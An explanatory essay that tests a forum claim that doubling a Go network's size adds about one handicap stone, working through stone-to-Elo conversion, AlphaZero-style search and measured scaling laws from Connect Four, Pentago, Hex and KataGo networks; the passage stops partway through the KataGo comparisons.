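# How much a larger network adds to Go playing strength, and how wide the human range of skill is

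## The claim that a doubling of network size is worth one stone

In the two-player board game Go, the difference in skill between two players is measured in stones, meaning the number of free stones the weaker player must put on the board before the game starts to make it even. Computers now play Go better than any human. Most of the programs that do so follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. In this design, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters) learns the game by playing against itself. Researchers have trained programs of this kind with networks of many sizes, measured by the number of parameters. So one can ask how many times larger a network has to be to get from the level of a weak human player to the level of the best one.

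One answer, about 1,000 times, comes from a comment under *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a post from about 2021 on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. The post concerns the cost of running AI models after training. Writing 750 words with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost 6 cents at the time. The post estimated that the same words would cost $60 from a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, about as much as a good human writer, so the first model to match humans might not transform the economy straight away. One participant objected that the hardware was far cheaper than OpenAI's prices suggested, and that a human-level model would soon surpass the best humans anyway. Another asked how anyone could make a principled estimate of the time needed to cross the human range. Go's history seemed to suggest that years or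 decades would pass after machines matched the average human, and that they would then cross the whole range in a few months, which the questioner found hard to believe.

The commenter guessed that if people trained extensively at Go, perhaps 10 stones would separate an "unusually bad human" from the best one, and that a doubling of network size is worth about one stone around AlphaZero's size and strength. Ten stones would therefore take ten doublings, which multiply network size by 1,024, or about 1,000. (The post's author gives roughly the same ratio for the step from GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to GPT-3.) The commenter cited no data for either number and described the second as a rough guess from an earlier look at the question. The commenter also attributed the speed of the final advance in Go to rapid growth in research effort.

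This guess is worth examining at length because people have measured most of what goes into it, and checking it requires only some care about units.

### Stones and ranks

In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview about rebuilding a Go program of this family, Jang (2026) calls Go a very simple game that is quick to implement on a computer. Black and White take turns placing one stone on an intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and Black goes first. Stones do not move once they are on the board. A player captures an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Moving first is an advantage, so in an even game White receives a few points of compensation.

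In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board, usually nine at most. If two players each win about half their games when Black starts with four stones, the gap between them is four stones. Handicaps work less well in chess. A player can give up a knight or a rook, but these steps are crude and unequal, and they change the character of the game more than a few extra stones do in Go.

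A difference of one amateur rank should equal one handicap stone. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve, down to 1 kyu. The next rank up is 1 dan, and from there the numbers rise, to about 7 dan in Europe. A 5-kyu player should need six stones against a 2-dan player: four for the ranks between 5 kyu and 1 kyu, one for the step to 1 dan and one for the step to 2 dan.

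Professionals have a separate dan scale, which also runs from 1 to 9. Professional associations award these ranks as titles, and the steps between them are much smaller than a stone. A 9-dan professional could not give a 1-dan professional anything close to an eight-stone handicap. In discussions of computer Go, a reader who confuses the two scales will badly misjudge how far a good amateur is from the top.

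### Ratings and playing strength

Studies of Go programs rarely report results in stones. They have the programs play even games against each other and turn the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

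The formula gives one half when D = 0 and 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1, when D = 400. It can also be used to calculate the rating gap from a result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's summary of its full evaluation of the system, that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The odds are 0.61/0.39, or about 1.56, and multiplying their base-10 logarithm by 400 shows that AlphaZero was about 78 Elo points stronger.

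Behind the Elo formula stands an older and simpler model, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Give every player a positive number, a playing strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then A's expected score is

E = a / (a + b).

A player with three times the strength of an opponent scores 3/4. The two formulas agree if

Elo rating = 400 × log10(playing strength) + a constant,

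where the constant only fixes where the scale begins. Elo is thus a logarithm of playing strength. Adding a fixed number of Elo points multiplies strength by a fixed factor: 400 points make it ten times as large, and about 120 points double it. This matters for the question about networks. Suppose that every doubling of network size adds the same number of Elo points. Then every doubling multiplies playing strength by the same factor, and strength grows as a power of network size. The power in question, the size exponent, is the number of Elo points per doubling divided by 120. A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of size and a power law in playing strength are the same finding in two notations.

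Elo points and stones both measure skill, but the number of Elo points that corresponds to one stone depends on the level of play. A contributor to the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* gives the width of a rank in the European Go Federation's historical results as about 50 Elo points around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan. By the formula above, a player one rank stronger than an opponent wins 57% of even games at 10 kyu, 64% at 1 dan and 76% at 7 dan. Strong players make fewer gross mistakes, so an edge of one stone decides more of their games. These figures come from a forum post and should be trusted no more than that, but one would expect an increase of this kind, and anyone converting between the two scales has to state the level at which the conversion applies.

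### How an AlphaZero-style system works

An AlphaZero-style system consists of a neural network and a search procedure that uses it. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs, the policy and the value. The policy is a probability for each possible move, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

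Before each move the program runs a search, Monte Carlo tree search, that builds up a branching record of possible continuations. It starts from the position on the board and follows moves down through the record. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has found so far beyond that move, P is the probability the policy gave the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the present position, n is the number of times it has taken this move, and c is a constant. The first term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well. The second term is larger for moves with a high policy probability and few tries so far. When the search reaches a position not yet in the record, it runs the network on it once, adds it to the record, and uses the new value to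 update the averages along the path it took, which completes one visit. After a set number of visits, or when time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits from the current position on the board.

The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, and training uses these to improve the network. The system plays games against itself, choosing moves with some randomness so that the games differ. For each position, it stores the share of visits each move received and, once the game is over, who won. A learning step then adjusts the parameters to bring the policy closer to those shares and the value closer to the actual result. The adjusted network improves the search, which then produces better games for the next round of training.

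AlphaZero began this loop with random play, knowing only the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues report that after 30 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and that its training for Go took about 13 days. Their learning curve covers 700,000 training steps of 4,096 board positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions. Jang estimates that work which took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars can now be repeated for a few thousand dollars of rented computing. This is part of the reason people outside the large companies can train a series of networks and compare them.

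Three quantities in this description affect how well the program plays, and a claim about network size must distinguish them. Network size is the number of parameters, which largely determines how much arithmetic each visit takes among networks of similar design. The operator can change the number of visits per move at any time, even after training. Training compute is the total arithmetic used for self-play and learning.

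Changing a network's size can also change how much it searches and how much it trains. In DeepMind's evaluation matches, each program had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, on a fixed machine. Under such conditions, a network twice the size needs about twice the arithmetic per position, so it completes only about half as many visits, and the reduced search offsets part of the gain from better judgement. With a fixed amount of training compute, a larger network also plays and trains on fewer games. If that amount is small, the larger network may end up weaker than a smaller one that trained on more games.

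The commenter on LessWrong did not specify what stays fixed while the network doubles. The discussion was about the cost of running models, so the most natural reading is that both networks have had enough training to reach the strength their size allows and that both get the same number of visits. The larger network then needs about twice as much computation per move, and the factor of 1,000 in size is also a factor of about 1,000 in computation per move. If thinking time is fixed instead, a doubling must be worth less, and the ratio of sizes across the human range is higher.

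### Attained range and trained range

The phrase "human range" is also ambiguous, but the commenter was explicit about its meaning. The attained range is the spread of skill among people as they are, including those who have never played, hobbyists, and the few who have studied the game since early childhood. The commenter pointed out that Go programs took decades to cross this range. The trained range is the spread of skill there would be if everyone trained extensively. The commenter guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with practice, and on that basis estimated that the trained range spans about 10 stones from an unusually bad player to the best.

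If each doubling of network size adds one stone, the required size grows exponentially with the number of stones. On the customary scale, the kyu ranks alone cover about 30 stones, so going from beginner to just 1 dan would require a network 2^30, or about a billion, times as large.

Such a figure would also be meaningless as a statement about network size. AlphaZero went from random moves to a level above the program that beat Lee Sedol using one network of fixed size, so training alone accounted for the entire attained range. When researchers compare networks of different sizes, they try to give each one the training it needs before measuring it, so any remaining difference reflects how strong a network of each size can become with training. The comparable human difference is between two people who have both practised for years. The estimate therefore makes sense only if it concerns the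 trained range.

Nobody has observed the full range of Go skill among people who have trained extensively. People who find that they have no gift for Go mostly stop playing, and few of them put in ten years of daily study first. Lists of ranked players therefore mix differences in aptitude with differences in practice, and they leave out nearly everyone who would define the lower end of the range. The "unusually bad human" who has trained extensively is close to hypothetical, so the 10-stone figure is harder to check than the effect of doubling a network's size, which researchers can measure by training two networks.

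### The chain of factors

With the units in place, the estimate comes down to a short calculation:

doublings needed = stones in the range × Elo points per stone ÷ Elo points per doubling of network size

ratio of sizes = 2^(doublings needed)

In the comment, a doubling is worth exactly one stone, so the two Elo factors cancel and only the 10 remains. Testing the comment requires each factor separately, because the evidence on human players is largely in stones and ranks, while the evidence on networks is in Elo.

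The ratio grows exponentially with the number of doublings, so modest errors in the factors cause large errors in the ratio. If the trained range is 12 stones and everything else stays the same, the ratio is 4,096. With 8 stones it is 256. If a doubling is worth only half a stone, ten stones take twenty doublings and the ratio exceeds a million. If a doubling is worth two stones, the ratio is 32. Estimating the ratio to within a factor of ten requires knowing the number of doublings to within about three.

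The cancellation also assumes that a doubling is worth one stone across the whole range. That guess applies around AlphaZero's size and strength, but the ten stones in question lie below that level, most of them well below it. Suppose a doubling adds 200 Elo points at every size. By the European figures, it would then be worth one stone among 7-dan players but two among 1-dan players, and fewer than ten doublings would cover the range. The number would be lower still if small networks gain more from a doubling than large ones do, and higher if they gain less. A careful estimate therefore has to go up the range stone by stone, dividing the Elo width of each stone by the gain per doubling at that level, rather than multiply one typical value by another.

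## How strength grows with network size in small board games

The gain from doubling network size is the easiest of these factors to measure, but measuring it in Go takes a lot of compute because every network in a series must be trained until it is close to its maximum strength. The cleanest experiments therefore use smaller games.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) studied Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. In Pentago, players place a marble on a 6-by-6 board and then rotate one of its four quadrants, and five in a row wins. A player has at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, but Connect Four games last longer, averaging about 25 moves against 17. Software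 can play Connect Four perfectly and Pentago almost perfectly, so it provides a fixed reference for the ratings.

Each network had two layers of artificial neurons (units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs), followed by one layer for the policy and one for the value. Every neuron was connected to every neuron in the layer before. All layers of a network had the same width, which Neumann and Gros varied from 4 to 256 neurons. These dimensions imply that the Connect Four networks ranged from about 600 to about 230,000 parameters, a ratio of nearly 400. Because two training runs of the same program can end at different strengths, Neumann and Gros trained each size six times from different random starting points, or seeds. Every run in the size comparison lasted 10,000 training steps. They kept nearly all other settings from the example code of OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source collection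 of games and learning algorithms. They then played the agents against each other, 1,326 in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

Every agent searched 300 positions per move, regardless of network size. The experiment therefore matches the most natural reading of the LessWrong comment, in which both networks have ample training and the same number of visits.

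In both games, Elo rose along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The slopes correspond to size exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Writing N for the number of parameters, the Connect Four result says that

playing strength ∝ N^0.88,

and since Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of playing strength, a doubling of N adds

400 × 0.88 × log10(2) ≈ 106 Elo points.

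In Connect Four, a network with twice as many parameters is 2^0.88, or 1.84, times as strong as the smaller one, so its expected score against it is 1.84 / 2.84, about 65%. Ten times the parameters add 352 Elo points, for an expected score of 88%. In Pentago, a doubling adds 105 points. The advantage depends only on the ratio of sizes, so a network of 2,000 parameters has the same edge over one of 1,000 as a network of 100,000 has over one of 50,000.

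Because the exponents are nearly identical, Neumann and Gros suggest that a whole class of games may share them. Two games are weak evidence for that, and Neumann and Gros emphasize the existence of a power law more than the value of its exponent, which better-tuned training could change.

### How much the exponent depends on the conditions

Neumann and Gros's earlier results show how much the exponent can vary. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper also from 2022, they ran most of the training for only 2,000 steps, which they considered long enough for the largest networks to converge. The exponents were 0.35 for Connect Four and 0.65 for Pentago, or 42 and 78 Elo points per doubling of network size. A deeper Connect Four network trained for 4,000 steps gave 0.43.

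Training time probably explains much of the difference. In the longer runs, Neumann and Gros saw the exponent climb during training, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards its final value. Small networks reach their limit early, so a comparison that stops too soon underestimates how strong the large ones can become. Between the papers, they also raised the number of opening moves that the agents partly randomise in Connect Four self-play from 5 to 15, and they report that this setting strongly affects learning. Connect Four is also the game whose exponent rose most. A figure for Elo per doubling is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the largest network had finished learning.

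The straight-line relation itself looks more reliable. Elo assumes a particular relation between rating differences and results, so in the first paper Neumann and Gros also used PolyRank, a method that estimates this relation from the games. The ratings still rose linearly with the logarithm of network size, flattening slightly for the larger networks. The agents also all learned in the same way and may share weaknesses, which would distort ratings based on games among themselves. To test this, Neumann and Gros weakened a perfect Connect Four solver by varying degrees with random moves, which gave them opponents ranging from perfect to very weak. Ratings based only on games that involved these opponents gave almost the same exponent.

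The condition of equal visits matters more. It lets the larger network use more computation per move, and the 106 points are the value of a doubling under that condition. A further Connect Four test instead gave every agent the same amount of arithmetic per move, so the smallest networks searched up to a hundred times as many positions as the largest. Strength still grew with size among the smaller networks, but more slowly, and the largest networks fell below the trend.

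### The ceiling at perfect play

Strength stops rising with network size at the upper end of the range, because a network and its search already find a best move in nearly every position and a larger network has few errors left to correct. In Connect Four, the levelling off begins where agents come within 10 Elo points of the solver, and Neumann and Gros left the networks beyond that point out of the fit. Pentago agents also levelled off, near the strength of a reference player that Neumann and Gros built from their strongest agent, with ten times the search and a 4-terabyte database of solved positions for the opening moves.

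Go must also have such a ceiling, but nobody knows how far above today's programs it lies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how performance measures respond to growing computation, argues that strength may have no bound in games whose best play is unknown, and that in a game without draws, a player's strength relative to a fixed opponent can keep rising indefinitely. The ceiling matters little for the human range, because all human players are weaker than the best programs.

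### What a larger network costs to train

Neumann and Gros also measured how strength grows with training compute. They counted the arithmetic of self-play and ignored the learning steps, which took far less: the networks evaluated about 2,000 positions in play for every one they learned from. For each amount of compute, they then picked out the strongest agent that had used no more than that amount. These best agents also follow a straight line in Elo, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. A doubling of training compute is thus worth

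400 × 0.55 × log10(2) ≈ 66 Elo points,

or an expected score of 59%, provided that the network has the best size for the compute available.

The two exponents together indicate how that best size should grow. If strength is proportional to N^0.88 and also, along the line of best agents, to C^0.55, where C is training compute, then

best N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62.

The unrounded figures give 0.62 for Connect Four and 0.63 for Pentago. The derivation is somewhat loose, because the size law describes networks that have finished learning, while the best agents for a given amount of compute stop training well before then. The predicted slope still fits the sizes of the best agents in both games.

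The relation implies that each doubling of network size requires about three times the training compute. If it held over the full range in the LessWrong estimate, a network 1,000 times as large would need about 60,000 times the compute to train. The estimate concerns the compute needed to run the network, which would be only 1,000 times as high.

Agents with larger networks were also consistently stronger than smaller agents trained on the same number of positions. But larger networks need more arithmetic for each position, so they still take a lot of computation to train. They also needed more play to reach the line of best agents.

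Neumann and Gros then placed DeepMind's Go programs on the same plot, using other researchers' estimates of their training compute. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fall far below the line for Connect Four and Pentago. If the line applied to them, DeepMind could have reached a higher rating in the same training time with networks up to 100 times as large. The training curves are consistent with this, as both programs improved very little over a long final stretch of training. But Go, chess and shogi are much larger games, and DeepMind's networks have a different design, so the line may not apply. A fit to a third game, Oware, also suggests that the two programs' networks were too small, but by much less. DeepMind may also have kept its networks small to allow more search within the time limit.

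A program with a small network and a great deal of training is convenient for estimating Elo per doubling of network size, because it is close to the limit that its size allows and the size exponent describes networks at that limit.

### Training compute and strength in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that Elo in Hex rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Two Hex players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The board can be any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the program. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with networks from a single neuron up to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Every snapshot played 1,024 games against each of the others for its board size. Jones set the top of the Elo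 scale using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9.

On every board, ratings stay near the level of random play until compute passes some threshold, then climb steadily and level off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, and a single slope fits all seven boards. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and widens the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points. Curves that Jones fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

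Jones summarizes the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros, working from the same data, give an exponent of about 1.3, which does not quite match. Winning two thirds of games means odds of 2 to 1, so doubling compute would double playing strength, the exponent would be 1, and ten times the compute would add 400 points. Jones's fitted slope is 510 points for ten times the compute. Dividing by 400 gives an exponent of 1.28, or about 1.3, and at that slope the player with twice the compute wins about 71% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. When Jones rated all agents by their games against one top agent, the slope was 600 points, an exponent of 1.5, though with more noise.

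Jones also notes that a toy model gives the same two thirds. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Jones wondered whether Hex might work similarly, with each agent drawing on a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, though he allowed that the match could be a coincidence. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove that the best of n independent attempts is 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points ahead of the best of m, whatever continuous distribution the attempts come from. They use 400 points per tenfold increase in computation as a baseline for language-model agents, because an agent that gains less than this would do better to start afresh. A tenfold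 increase in training compute adds somewhat more than 400 points in Hex, but only 220 in Connect Four and Pentago.

Nobody has explained the gap between 1.3 and 0.55. Neumann and Gros mention that the games differed and that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, whereas theirs kept the same depth. Jones also trained his networks differently, using a program he wrote and tuned specifically for small boards.

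Jones did not fit a separate law for network size, but a rough lower limit follows if the relation between the exponents also holds in Hex. The best network size is unlikely to grow faster than training compute, since larger networks would then train on ever fewer positions, so the size exponent should be at least as large as the compute exponent. Doubling the network size in Hex would then add at least 150 Elo points. This estimate relies on a relation supported in only two other games, but it gives some idea of how much the value of a doubling might vary between games.

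### A possible reason for the power law

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) offer an explanation, borrowed from research on language models, for why strength grows as a power of network size. Under Zipf's law, which linguists know from word counts, an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. If the exponent is 1, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a language model learns many small, separate tasks whose frequencies follow this law. In their account, the model learns the most common tasks first, and each takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A larger model can therefore learn more tasks, but the added ones are increasingly rare, so its error falls as a power of its size.

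Board positions follow Zipf's law too, for reasons an idealised game can show. If players choose at random among b moves each turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, b^t positions are possible after t turns and each appears in one game out of b^t. A position's frequency rank is also roughly b^t, so its frequency is about one over its rank. Neumann and Gros found Zipf curves with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0 in the games that AlphaZero agents played during training.

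Two pieces of evidence suggest that the Zipf curve of position frequencies matters for strength. When trained Connect Four agents were made to pick moves more or less randomly, within a range where they remained just as likely to choose a best move, the Zipf curve and the size exponent changed together. Networks also judge common positions more accurately than rare ones, which is surprising because common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by brute calculation.

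The theory does not yet fully explain the number 0.88. In its original form, the size exponent equals the Zipf exponent minus 1, which would be zero or negative for these games. Errors also rise gradually from common to rare positions, without the sharp break between learned and unlearned tasks that the theory assumes. In addition, the theory concerns prediction error, while Elo depends on game results. In the 2022 experiments, error on a set of solved positions poorly predicted which agents won. Neumann and Gros say that they lack a full theory linking the frequency of positions to playing strength.

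### Games in which larger networks do worse

The 2024 paper also describes two games, Oware and checkers, where the power law does not hold. In Oware, players move seeds around a board of twelve pits and capture some of them. In both games, strength grew with network size up to a point and then fell, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not caused by reaching perfect play. The large networks could in principle represent anything the smaller ones had learned, but they did not learn it in training.

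Neumann and Gros connect this to how the games end. In both, players remove pieces until few are left, and a nearly empty board allows only a small number of arrangements. The same endings therefore rank among the most common positions in the training data. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up instead, and late positions rarely repeat. The large Oware networks became very accurate on these endings, which even a modest search can solve, but worse at openings, where judgement matters most. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell at first, then rose towards the end of training.

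Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings but not endings because the likely result from an early position changes as the agents improve, while the result from an almost finished game stays the same. This remains a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data does not solve the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. When they first saw the failure in Oware in 2022, they suspected the format in which the network receives the board. In a toy problem with the same failure, they fixed it by letting a new network generate games only after it had beaten the current one, as AlphaGo Zero did.

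Go games usually end with a crowded board, so this account gives no reason to expect inverse scaling in Go. But it shows that playing strength can follow a power law across small and medium networks and then fall at the next size up.

### Later work and the step to Go

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the size measurement. For board games, the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) relies on Jones and on Neumann and Gros. Recent papers on self-play compare sizes in passing. *PureTD* (2026) tests several backgammon networks but does not train the smaller ones to convergence. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a larger network caught up with the smaller one it grew out of but did not overtake it in the training time available, which again shows that a short run can easily hide the benefit of size.

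The nearest parallel comes from single-player video games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, turned two such games into contests by counting the agent with the higher score as the winner. Ten times the training compute added 241 Elo points in the shooting game Starpilot and 224 in the survival game Craftax, close to the 220 for Connect Four and Pentago, although the learning method involved no search. The best network size grew more slowly, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43. With 100 times more compute than the largest run used in the fit, the agents in both games were about 80 points weaker than predicted. In Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one for a stretch before falling behind again, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law holds for every environment.

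Applying the figure of 106 Elo points per doubling from Connect Four to Go is therefore an extrapolation in several respects. A Go board has 361 points, against 42 cells in Connect Four and 81 on the largest board that Jones used. Jones found the same slope on seven boards, which is the best reason to think that board size alone does not change the gain, but his result concerns training compute within one game. Go programs also use networks that apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board, while the fully connected networks of Neumann and Gros do not. Jones puts ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, at roughly 20 million parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the largest Connect Four network. The LessWrong estimate also spans a factor of 1,000 in network size, while the experiments covered a factor of about 400, even counting the largest networks, which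 the fit left out.

None of the agents played against people either. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* that Elo measures strength only relative to a particular set of opponents. A 106-point gap between two related programs need not represent the same difference in skill as a 106-point gap between two human players.

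If the figure did carry over, a doubling would be worth about two stones among 10-kyu players, one stone around 1 dan and half a stone around 7 dan, based on the European ratings. The commenter's guess of one stone, which was meant for networks near AlphaZero's level, would then be about right for a good amateur but twice the correct value for the strongest amateurs.

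## What larger networks gain in Go

The figure of 106 Elo points per doubling comes from Connect Four. Go programs provide more direct evidence, with networks from about 1 million to about 200 million parameters, but nobody trained these networks to study the effect of size. Developers usually moved to a larger network once the smaller one had nearly stopped improving, so the larger one also trained for longer, often with better methods and on games between stronger players. If we divide the rating gap by the number of doublings, the result includes the effects of these other changes as well as the effect of size.

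### Blocks, channels and parameters

Go programmers name networks by their shape, so a b20c256 network has 20 blocks and 256 channels. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the design used by KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. For each point on the board, the network stores a list of numbers that describe the situation there, one for each channel. A block updates these lists in two steps, each of which calculates the new list at a point from the old lists at that point and its eight neighbours, using the same rule everywhere on the board. The block then adds the result to the lists it started with. More blocks let information travel farther across the board, and more channels leave room for more features at each point.

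Each step turns c numbers at each of 9 points into c new numbers, which takes 9 × c × c parameters. With two steps per block,

parameters ≈ 18 × blocks × channels².

Without the input and output layers, which are small by comparison, a b20c256 network (20 blocks, 256 channels) has about 23.6 million parameters. Doubling the number of blocks doubles this count, and doubling the number of channels quadruples it. The arithmetic per visit grows in the same proportion, so Wu uses blocks × channels² as a rough measure of the computation a network needs.

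### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in two sizes, both with 256 channels. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, reports that the 20-block version reached superhuman strength in 3 days and the 40-block version reached an estimated rating of 5,185 in 40 days. The larger network was twice the size but trained for 13 times as long. Without a 20-block network that also trained for 40 days, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from size.

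Facebook's two models differ less in size, but comparing them is no more reliable. Both have 20 blocks, but the prototype has 224 channels and the final model has 256, which gives the final model 1.31 times as many parameters, or 0.39 of a doubling. Tian and colleagues put it about 150 Elo points ahead, which would mean 390 points per doubling. However, they trained the prototype with a mixture of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's procedures and changed the code along the way. They also found that strength fluctuated a great deal between snapshots of the same training run. At the end of the main run, the network beat the prototype in 60% of games, a lead of only 70 points. Because the models are so close in size, the choice of snapshot alone can halve the estimated gain per doubling.

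Tian and colleagues also matched the prototype against Leela Zero, a volunteer project that was then the strongest open-source rival. At 50 seconds per move, the prototype won 980 games and lost 18 against a network with 15 blocks and 192 channels, a gap of about 700 points. Nearly all of that gap must come from training, because the prototype had 1.8 times as many parameters. If size explained the whole gap, each doubling would add more than 800 points, even though equal thinking time puts the larger network at a disadvantage. In a smaller experiment, Tian and colleagues trained two same-size 5-block networks for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and the other with AlphaZero's. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure won all 100 games.

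### KataGo's networks

KataGo provides much better evidence because its developers rated networks of many sizes against each other and recorded how each one was trained. The project page describes three private runs. The first took 7 days in February 2019, and the second took 19 days in May and June of that year. The third, called g170, ran from December 2019 to June 2020. It trained for 157 days, using about 46 graphics processors for most of that time. A public run, kata1, continued from g170 in November 2020, with volunteers generating the games on their own computers.

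The private runs started with small networks so that early training took less compute. Each next larger network trained on the games that the current network played against itself, and took over self-play once it began to surpass the smaller one. Some of the smaller networks then kept training on games played by their successors, which the developers call extended training.

The table lists the main network sizes. The ratings come from tens of thousands of games within a pool of g170 and older networks, at 1,200 visits per move, and their zero point is arbitrary. Parameter counts for the older networks follow from the formula above.

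| Network | Parameters (millions) | Elo at 1,200 visits | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| b6c96 | 1.0 | −1,184 | Played the first 0.75 days of g170 |
| b10c128 | 2.9 | −280, later 300 | Until day 1.75, then extended training |
| b15c192 | 10.0 | 512, later 935 | Until day 7.5, then extended training |
| b20c256 | 23.6 | 1,293, later 1,645 | Until day 38.5, then extended training to day 157 |
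| b30c320 | 55.3 | 1,643, later 1,908 | Day 117 and day 157 |
| b40c256 | 47.2 | 1,687, later 1,919 | Day 117 and day 157 |
| b60c320 | 111 | None on this scale | Public run, used for self-play from January 2022 |
| b18c384nbt | About 22 | None on this scale | Newer design, in the public run from March 2023 |
| b28c512nbt | 2.8 times b18 | None on this scale | Newer design, in the public run from May 2024 |
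| b40c768nbt | 8.9 times b18 | None on this scale | Newer design, trained outside the public run, added April 2026 |

The rating rises by 3,103 points from the first network in the table to the final b40c256, while the number of parameters grows 47-fold, or 5.6 doublings. That is 557 points per doubling, five times the figure for Connect Four.

Training accounts for much of this rise. The 20-block network gained 686 points with no change in size, from 959 on day 15.5 to 1,645 at the end of the run. Better methods also produced higher-rated networks in the same training time. After 7.5 days, g170's 15-block network was rated 512, compared with 327 for its counterpart from the 2019 run. The 2019 run ended with a 20-block network about as strong, at equal visits, as a 40-block network from the middle of Leela Zero's history.

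A jump in strength when a larger network takes over can also overstate how much the added size helps. Strength rose sharply at the switch in one of Wu's shorter test runs, but he suspects that the smaller network had overfitted to a limited number of games and that part of the gain came from correcting this.

### Networks that learned from the same games

A fair test of size compares networks that have learned from the same data. KataGo's file names make it possible to find such networks, because each name records how many positions the run had generated when the developers saved the network. The next table gives the gain per doubling for several steps within g170 and marks the fair comparisons.

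| Step | Doublings | Elo gain | Elo per doubling | Fair test of size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 to b10, end of self-play | 1.57 | 904 | 577 | No, b10 had 2.5 times the data |
| b10 to b15, end of self-play | 1.75 | 792 | 451 | No, b15 had 2.2 times the data |
| b15 to b20, end of self-play | 1.25 | 781 | 627 | No, b20 had 3.1 times the data |
| b10 extended to b20, day 15.5 | 3.00 | 659 | 220 | Roughly, b20 had 9% more data |
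| b15 extended to b20, day 27.5 | 1.25 | 300 | 241 | Roughly, b20 had 4% more data |
| b15 extended to b20, day 38.5 | 1.25 | 358 | 288 | Yes |
| b20 to b40c256, day 47 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 | Yes, but b40 was still catching up |
| b20 to b40c256, day 117 | 1.00 | 158 | 158 | Yes |
| b20 to b30, day 117 | 1.23 | 114 | 93 | Yes |
| b20 to b40c256, day 157 | 1.00 | 274 | 274 | Partly, the learning rates differed |

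The apparent gain from 15 to 20 blocks is 627 points per doubling, but it falls to 288 or less when the 15-block network also learns from the later games, so that the two networks' training data match.

The step from b20c256 to b40c256 is the cleanest comparison in the table because the two networks have the same number of channels and the larger has exactly twice as many blocks. The larger network's lead grew from 60 points on day 47 to about 100 between days 64 and 96, and to 158 on day 117. It then stayed between 133 and 151 until the final stage. The size exponent in Connect Four also rose during training. By day 117, the 20-block network had trained on more examples than the 40-block network, 4.4 billion against 3.7 billion, so the comparison does not favour the larger network.

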